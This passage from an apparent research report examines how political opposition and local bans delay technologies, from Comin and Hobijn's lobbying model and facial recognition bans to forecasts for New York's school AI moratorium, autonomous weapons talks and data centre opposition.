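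Clearview's search totals remain the best national measure of activity, and they are consistent with a delay of up to two years for that one supplier. There is no evidence of a longer national delay, and a shorter one would be hard to detect.

### When an older technology has something to lose

*Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2005) tested on a much larger scale whether political resistance slows new technologies, though the resistance it studied came from businesses that the technologies threatened. It covered 20 technologies, from steamships and steel furnaces to mobile phones, in 23 leading industrial economies, with data going back as far as 215 years.

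Comin and Hobijn had no direct measure of lobbying, so they looked for a pattern that only lobbying should produce. Some of the technologies, such as the telephone, were only moderately better than what they replaced, while others, such as the telegraph, were so superior that nobody would have kept using the old method. They also estimated how easily an industry could win favours in each country from measures of democracy, military rule, the courts and the legislature's independence. If lobbying matters, governments that are easy to lobby should slow the moderately better technologies more than the far superior ones.

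Their model explains why. Suppose a new technology is d times as productive as the old one, both cost c to make, and the old producers persuade the government to add a cost of τ to the new one. Users still switch at once if

d × (c / (c + τ))^α ≥ 1

where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output depends on the amount of equipment used. If α is 0.5 and regulation doubles the cost, the new technology must be at least 1.41 times as productive to win. One that is 1.3 times as productive loses, so paying for the barrier is worthwhile. One that is ten times as productive wins anyway, and lobbying against it would be a waste of money.

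The data fit this pattern. Democracy and effective courts sped up the adoption of technologies with a close rival more than that of other technologies, while military rule and a freer legislature slowed it more. The estimated effect equals about half of the observed variation in how widely countries had adopted these technologies. Comin and Hobijn's best example is the railway. China, where boat owners and officials profited from canals, had only 829 kilometres of track by 1899. Spain and Portugal had no usable canals and reached that length 45 and 37 years earlier, although their governments were about as autocratic for some or all of that period.

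The effect of the courts disappears under several reasonable checks. The effects of democracy and military rule fall by about half when the calculation uses only changes over time within each country. The effect of the legislature's independence holds up better.

Facial recognition threatened few businesses of this kind. It competes with witnesses, officers' memories and detectives looking through mugshots, and no large industry depended on those. Most of the companies with money at stake lobbied against the bans, as Dave reported. By Comin and Hobijn's reasoning, the technology should have met little of the resistance that held back railways in China. The opposition came instead from civil liberties groups, which had no profits from an older product to protect.

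Their finding on democracy also doesn't apply to public protest. In their model, democracy speeds up adoption because voters punish politicians who do favours for old industries. Opponents of facial recognition won most of their restrictions through elected councils, state laws and courts, so in this case democratic institutions helped slow the technology.

### Unrest as a reason to buy

Protest can also increase demand for facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues found that local governments in China bought more of it after unrest in their areas. The researchers also found that using the technology can limit later unrest, as Taliaferro notes.

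The study shows that a government's fear of disorder can drive adoption. It doesn't show that campaigning against facial recognition backfires, because most of that unrest was not about cameras. Disorder has also strengthened the case for facial recognition in democracies, where many people's view of the technology depends on which crowd the police are scanning. US protesters in 2020 helped to win city bans and company pauses. Seven months later, rioters stormed the Capitol and the FBI used facial recognition to identify them, which complicated the case for a federal ban, according to Panoptic. British police likewise cite the suspects they identified after the riots of August 2024.

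### Lists of technologies that people stopped

In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) estimated for each case how many percentage points protest had added to the probability that the restraint would happen.

| Restraint | Estimated influence of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tougher UK emissions policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancelled Harvard balloon test | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt on modified crops | 30–50 |
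| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| Cancelled British geoengineering test | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
| Later nuclear arms treaties | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden dropping its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs | 1–10 |

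One person made these judgements. He spent two to four hours on each case and discloses that he had taken part in AI protests. Working that quickly led to some errors, such as his claim that Italy never introduced nuclear power, when it had four reactors.

Harrison's original formula was also wrong. He first defined influence as 100% minus the probability that the restraint would have happened without protests. Jobst Heitzig, a reader, objected that an event can happen without having been certain to. Suppose a ban had a 50% chance without protests and a 70% chance with them. The original formula gives the protests 50 percentage points of influence, but the right answer is 20. Harrison agreed and changed the definition, but he didn't say in his reply whether he had also lowered his numbers. If he didn't, they are too high.

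The estimates cover only whether a restraint happened, but they can be combined with how long it lasted. Europe's halt on modified crops lasted 67 months. If protest raised the probability of that halt by 30 to 50 percentage points, and the alternative was no halt rather than a shorter one, then protest accounts for 20 to 34 months of it on average.

Harrison chose cases in which restraint and protest had both occurred, so the table omits protests that achieved nothing and can't show how often protest works. Another reader pointed to a bias in the other direction, that people forget successful protests because the technology later looks as if it was bound to fail. Harrison also mentioned a study of 61 automated systems that Western governments cancelled between 2011 and 2020, some of which may have used facial recognition. He set it aside because he thought governments wanted those systems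 for reasons too different from those behind advanced AI. But the cancelled systems may be a better comparison for police technology than nuclear weapons are, because public bodies also buy police technology.

Maas, who worked on AI governance at the University of Cambridge, compiled a longer list of about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. He says that many need much more analysis. In his essay *Paths Untaken* (2022), he argues that such cases are more common than people think, because unbuilt technologies leave few traces. The list is therefore probably incomplete, and calculating a rate would also require the total number of promising technologies. Restraint would be fairly common (16%) if the 160 cases came from 1,000 promising technologies, but very rare (0.16%) if they came from 100,000.

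The reasons for restraint are also uncertain. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to culture, because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but weak batteries are an obvious alternative explanation.

### What separates long delays from short ones

The most informative evidence comes from pairs of cases that are alike in most ways but had very different delays. Judging by these pairs, the most important factor is whether the technology needs permission before it can be used. Italy's regulator held up live facial recognition for more than five years by insisting on a specific law, while British police could begin under their own policies. Nuclear reactors and genetically modified crops also needed permission. Reactor building paused for decades in the United States and Italy, and the EU approved no new genetically modified crops for five and a half years.

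The power to withhold permission did not always cause long delays. Funders had that power over research on dangerous viruses and recombinant DNA, yet the pauses lasted 38 months and seven months, respectively. In both fields, the scientists wanted to resume and could offer safety rules in return. Brazil banned modified soybeans, but farmers planted smuggled seed without permission.

The next factor is how much of the market a restriction covers and how quickly users can replace what they lose. This is the main difference between Amazon and Axon. Their pauses were equally long, but Amazon's probably caused a delay of days and Axon's a delay of years. Replacement was easy in Fresno, California, where the council approved plate readers from Axon in place of Flock's in December 2026, despite protests from residents (Morano, 2026, *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*).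 A count of cities leaving Flock could record Fresno as a win for opponents, although its police still have plate readers.

The third factor is what happens if politicians do nothing. Baltimore's and California's moratoriums ended because nobody extended them, while Amazon's pause continues partly because the company was waiting for a law that Congress never passed. Of the 25 US state and local restrictions without a fixed expiry date, 23 appear to still be in force. The exceptions are New Orleans and Virginia, which both rolled theirs back within 19 months.

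How much users miss the technology probably also affects how long a ban lasts, but the evidence for this is weaker. New Orleans lifted its ban during an extreme wave of murders, but Austin and Portland, Oregon, kept theirs through years of record murders. In most places a ban seems to have had no effect that voters would notice. Taliaferro compared crime from 2017 to 2023 in the eight Massachusetts cities and towns that had restrictions with crime in the state's other municipalities. Of 12 measures, only property damage showed a statistically significant change, even at the lenient 10% level. It rose by about four incidents per 100,000 people a month. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 12 tests. The 268-city study, however, found that adopting facial recognition reduced homicide. Both results could be right, because several of the Massachusetts police departments had hardly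 used it.

Of the factors that prolonged delays, broad public support for the opposition mattered least. In a 2022 survey that Taliaferro cites, 46% of US adults called police use of facial recognition a good idea and 27% a bad one, yet most city bans have survived. The Illinois settlement closed most of Clearview's private market without a mass movement. Italy is a counterexample, because its voters rejected nuclear power twice and no government could build a reactor in the face of that opposition.

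San Francisco fits the ranking worst. Its ban should have failed quickly, because it covers only one city's staff and officers can easily ask other police forces for help. But it has lasted seven and a half years with five known violations, perhaps because police had already stopped testing the technology when the ban passed, and perhaps because officers knew that a lawsuit or a reporter might expose them.

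## Forecasting the effect of opposition on other AI capabilities

A city's ban on facial recognition shows something about how long bans last, but very little about when most of a country's police will use the technology. To predict national adoption from a ban, a forecaster has to know how many users the ban covers and how easily they can get round it. The same is true of restrictions on other AI capabilities.

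### A procedure for making the forecast

Imagine a country where employers have begun using software that judges job applicants' emotions from video interviews, and campaigners want cities to ban it.

The forecaster starts by naming the capability, the user, the place and the level of use. For example, the forecaster might estimate how much a campaign will delay the date when a quarter of the country's large employers use the software to screen applicants, because "Will the campaign slow the software?" is too vague to answer.

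The next step is to find a base rate, meaning how often something happened in comparable cases. The kind of restriction matters more here than the kind of technology. Of the 25 US state and local restrictions on facial recognition without a fixed expiry date, 23 appear to be still in force, so a city ban on the interview software would probably last for years. Pauses with an end date have a weaker record. Baltimore's and California's expired, while Amazon extended its one-year pause. With so few cases, a simple correction keeps the forecaster from ever concluding that something is impossible or certain:

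p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of past cases and k is the number in which the event happened. One of the three past dated pauses was extended, which gives 2/5, so the starting estimate is a 40% chance that the next one will be extended.

The forecaster then adjusts for how the new case differs. The most important differences are whether users need permission and how easily they can find a substitute. Visible equipment makes opposition easier to organise and violations easier to notice. Strong state demand usually leads to exemptions, since governments rarely restrict their own police and armies as tightly as they restrict others. The size of each adjustment is a judgement, and recording each one separately lets other people disagree with one part of the forecast without rejecting all of it.

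The forecast should include a range for the delay and, because the delay itself can't be observed, a dated event that would show whether the forecast was going wrong. For example, anyone can check whether the first city ban is still in force in 2030, or whether the largest supplier has left the market.

### The average delay across a country

A simple formula converts local restrictions into an average delay for the country:

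D = c × (1 − l) × P

The average delay is D = c(1 − l)P, where c is the share of users the restrictions cover, l is the share of the restricted use that continues through leakage, and P is the length of the pause. Suppose that cities with 10% of the country's large employers ban the interview software for four years, and that a quarter of the use continues anyway, perhaps through recruitment agencies in other cities. The average delay is then 0.10 × 0.75 × 4 = 0.3 years (less than four months).

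A national ban of the same length with the same leakage would cause a delay of 1 × 0.75 × 4, or three years. Leakage would probably fall too, because employers could no longer use an agency in the next city. At 10% leakage the delay would be 3.6 years. Extending a four-year ban from a tenth of employers to all of them would therefore add far more delay than making the local bans last twice as long.

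In this example, the 0.3-year average combines a delay of about three years for employers in the cities with bans and no delay for the others.

The formula is also only an approximation. In the earlier example of a city whose detectives sent most of their photographs to the county sheriff, a four-year ban with 95% leakage gives a delay of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 years, or about two and a half months. The city actually reached its next level of use about four months late, because even a small shortfall takes a long time to make up when use grows slowly.

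Three effects are missing from the formula altogether:

- **Suppliers that leave.** If a fifth of the employers outside the ban cities bought from a company that quit the market, and each needed a year to replace it, the average delay would rise by 0.9 × 0.2 × 1, or 0.18 years.
- **Chilled investment.** Lawsuits can scare off the investors who would have paid for a better product, as Clearview's opponents in court said had happened to that company. If the next version reached everyone six months late, this would add more delay than all the city bans together.
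- **Users who would not have adopted anyway.** If half the employers in the ban cities had no interest in the software during those four years, the bans would delay only the other half, and the average would fall from 0.3 years to 0.15.

The first two make the formula's answer too low and the third makes it too high. There is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Chatbots in New York's schools

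Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT on school devices in December 2022, weeks after its release, and New York followed in January. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same (Mills Rodrigo, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, 2026). New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, dropped the city's restriction on 18 May 2023, after about four and a half months (Bloomberg Law, *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After 'Knee-Jerk' Ban*, 2023). Los Angeles was considering looser rules by August.

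Anyone forecasting from the record of city facial recognition bans would have expected these school blocks on ChatGPT to last for years. The better comparison was with administrative decisions, which one official can make and then reverse a week later without a vote. New York's block was also mild. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, Banks (2023) explained that schools could request access, as they could for YouTube, and attributed the block to educators' concerns and the risk of misuse. There was no organised public campaign to protest when he changed his mind.

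In March 2026, New York City proposed guidance that left most classroom use of AI by pupils to teachers' judgement. Parents protested, and thousands signed a petition for a moratorium, according to Gould (2026), in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*. Kamar Samuels, the new schools chancellor, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". On 2 September the city announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. It covers nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's enrolment, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), from the New York City Mayor's Office. Teachers may still plan lessons with AI, and the rules exempt some pupils, including those who need it because of a disability. Up to 50,000 high school pupils can join supervised trials. On the same day, Los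 Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on AI use on district devices for all its 378,000 pupils.

The two moratoriums cover about 2% of the roughly 49 million pupils in American public schools. Leakage is high because Google's search engine summarises results with generative AI by default, and design programs such as Canva and PowerPoint have it built in. Los Angeles told pupils not to interact with the search summaries, but they can hardly avoid reading them, as Klein (2026) points out in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, called it "a lazy argument" to say that because something is everywhere, schools shouldn't try to ban it. She also expects restrictions to push companies into removing the worst features. If she is right, the moratoriums could also affect pupils in districts that never adopted one, and the formula doesn't count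 that effect.

Children also have chatbots at home. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used one, as had nearly three-quarters of children by the age of 13. So a school moratorium can delay teaching with AI by a year while barely delaying children's use of it. Access at home is also uneven. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026) reports US surveys in which richer parents used AI more and encouraged their teenagers to use it more. A school ban might widen that gap, because it removes the access that all pupils share.

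New York seems about 60% likely to extend its moratorium in some form. The base rate for extending dated pauses is 40%, and the city's earlier reversal is a reason for a lower estimate. But this time the mayor supports the policy, and organised parents would fight its removal. The city has also set up a coalition of parents, teachers and others to study the results and recommend what to do next. The rules for the 2027–28 school year will show whether the moratorium has been extended.

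### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can identify and attack targets with little or no human oversight. After 13 years of UN talks, a conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to start drafting international rules over the next two years. The chair said the 128 participating states had agreed to this, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed them, The News International reported in *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The agreement did not settle whether the rules will be binding. One diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the agreement "disappointing" but said it "could have been much worse".

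The UN talks on AI weapons have not restricted anyone so far (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), so they have not directly delayed the technology. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been building up its drone forces.

In the formula, c should be based on the supporting countries' share of the forces that would otherwise use these weapons, not on the number of countries. A treaty that a hundred small armies obeyed would have little effect on world use if the biggest producers stayed out.

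There is also no outside body with the power over the American or Russian armed forces that Italy's data protection authority had over the interior ministry's cameras, so the main buyer of weapons itself decides whether to permit the purchase. Hidden software makes outside control even harder, because an inspector who looks at a drone can't easily tell whether a person or a program chooses its targets.

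A forecast for the next few years should put the delay in the main military powers close to zero. Campaigners can reply that international rules take decades, and that without their work states would not be drafting anything. That may be true, and a treaty could matter a great deal in the 2030s. The first good test comes in late 2028, when the drafting period ends. If any of the three named opponents agreed to join a binding text, that would be a reason to raise the estimate sharply.

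### Data centres

Data centres house the computers that companies use to train and run AI systems. They are the most promising of the three targets for opponents because they are large, stay in one place and usually need local permits. Residents can get a plate-reader contract cancelled after the cameras are up, but they can often stop a data centre before it is built.

Data Center Watch, which sells research on the political risks to data center projects, publishes the best-known count of opposition to them. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US projects worth about $130 billion from January to March 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) puts the number of opposition groups at 833. The total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion from April to June, according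 to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

Successful opposition can reduce the number of blocked projects, so the fall does not necessarily mean that opposition is weakening. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes local and state governments that now restrict data centres before any developer has proposed one. New York has launched the first statewide moratorium on new very large data centres, and Cleveland has paused some new projects. Developers who avoid such places have no projects there to be blocked.

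The counts have other weaknesses as an estimate of delay. They combine projects that lost a few months with projects that were cancelled. A developer refused in one county may build in the next, so a local refusal may not reduce the national total. Some projects would have been late anyway because they lacked electricity or equipment. A developer with a struggling project also has a motive to blame somebody else, as did the utilities that cancelled reactors.

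TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* (2026) reports that developers are also contesting refusals and have started to get them reversed. Most Americans still oppose data centers in their community, as the title shows, and legislators are responding. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban in early 2026. A second statewide moratorium would be the clearest sign that the delay was growing, while a run of successful appeals by developers would suggest that it was shrinking.

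### Low and high estimates for the three disputes

For schools, the level of use means routine classroom use by American public school pupils. For weapons, it means use across the world's armed forces up to the end of 2030. For data centres, it means total computing capacity in the United States.

| Dispute | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | 2% covered, 75% leakage, one year: 2 days | 10% covered, 25% leakage, three years: 2.7 months |
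| Autonomous weapons | No restriction: no delay | 10% covered, 25% leakage, two years: 1.8 months |
| Data centres | 5% covered, 75% leakage, one year: 5 days | 20% covered, 25% leakage, three years: 5.4 months |

Only the 2% and the one-year term of the school moratoriums come from data. The other numbers are guesses, and other people might reasonably choose different ones. The high estimate for schools assumes that districts with another 8% of the country's pupils copy New York and Los Angeles. The high estimate for weapons assumes a treaty that takes effect quickly without the largest producers. None of the estimated national delays reaches six months, though the delay within New York's elementary schools could easily exceed a year.

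The estimates cover only the direct effect of restrictions. They could be badly wrong for data centres if opposition led lenders to charge higher interest on every new project, even in places that welcome data centres.

### Six months in a fast-moving field

A delay of a few months, though far shorter than Italy's four decades without nuclear power, may matter more for AI than it would for a reactor, because AI changes so quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of what an AI system can do, has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost falls 13-fold in a year, to about 8% of its original level (0.53⁴).

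The price of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a system first reaches it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the price fell at a steady 13-fold a year, then after a delay of D years it would be 13^(−D) of its original level.

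| Delay | Price falls 20% a year | Price falls 4.7-fold a year | Price falls 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 years | 94% of the starting price | 63% | 46% |
| 1 year | 80% | 21% | 8% |
| 3 years | 51% | 1% | 0.05% |

A school that puts off adopting AI for a year may find that a tutor it could not afford has become almost free, or that every pupil's phone can do what the school banned. With an ordinary product, it would face much the same decision a year later, at a slightly lower price. A year's delay also gives legislators the same twelve months to write rules as it would for any other technology, but AI changes much more in that time.

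Falling prices can also shorten the delay. When a restriction ends, a user can buy the newest version on the first day and skip the ones in between, which American reactor builders could not do. Organisations still need time to train people and change how they work.

Cheap substitutes can weaken a restriction while it is still in force. The best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the leading systems by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. If protest persuaded a company to withdraw a general capability, a determined user with a good home computer might have a replacement within about a year, even if the company's pause lasted longer. In the interview software example, if leakage rose steadily from 25% to 100% over the four-year bans, it would average 62.5%, and the delay would be 0.10 × 0.375 × 4, or 0.15 years,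 half the original figure.

The 13-fold rate is approximate. Epoch AI measured it on tests of mathematics, science and games, and other measures produce different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on another. Investors may also be subsidising today's prices, as one reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected. Software is also often a small part of the total cost. Live facial recognition in London needs vans and officers, whose costs do not fall at anything like that rate.

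### Whether facial recognition is too narrow a guide

Facial recognition has one function, which a city council can define in a sentence. A general AI system can write, program, translate and search, and companies build it into products that people bought for other reasons. Its users include private firms and individuals that city councils don't supervise. On this view, the survival of a few dozen bans on one police tool is no evidence of whether protest could slow AI as a whole.

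The objection is right about AI as a whole, but most restrictions are much narrower. New York, for example, stopped pupils up to eighth grade from using generative AI at school. Like a facial recognition ban on a police department, this restricts specific users in a specific setting. A forecaster can treat each restricted use separately, assume more leakage than with facial recognition, and widen the range. The comparison with facial recognition is useful mostly for judging kinds of restriction. A one-year moratorium, for instance, can lapse whichever technology it covers.

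It's also unclear whether facial recognition would lead us to overestimate or underestimate delays to general AI. General AI systems have more substitutes and richer suppliers, which should shorten delays. But general AI may threaten many people's livelihoods, while facial recognition threatened hardly anyone's. Workers and companies with incomes to protect could fund longer campaigns than civil liberties groups can, much as China's canal interests held back railways.

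The reply is weakest for proposals to stop companies from training more capable systems at all. Such a halt would apply to a few developers and their data centres, so it would resemble the restrictions on reactors more than a police department's ban. For that reason, five searches by San Francisco detectives don't indicate how well it would hold.
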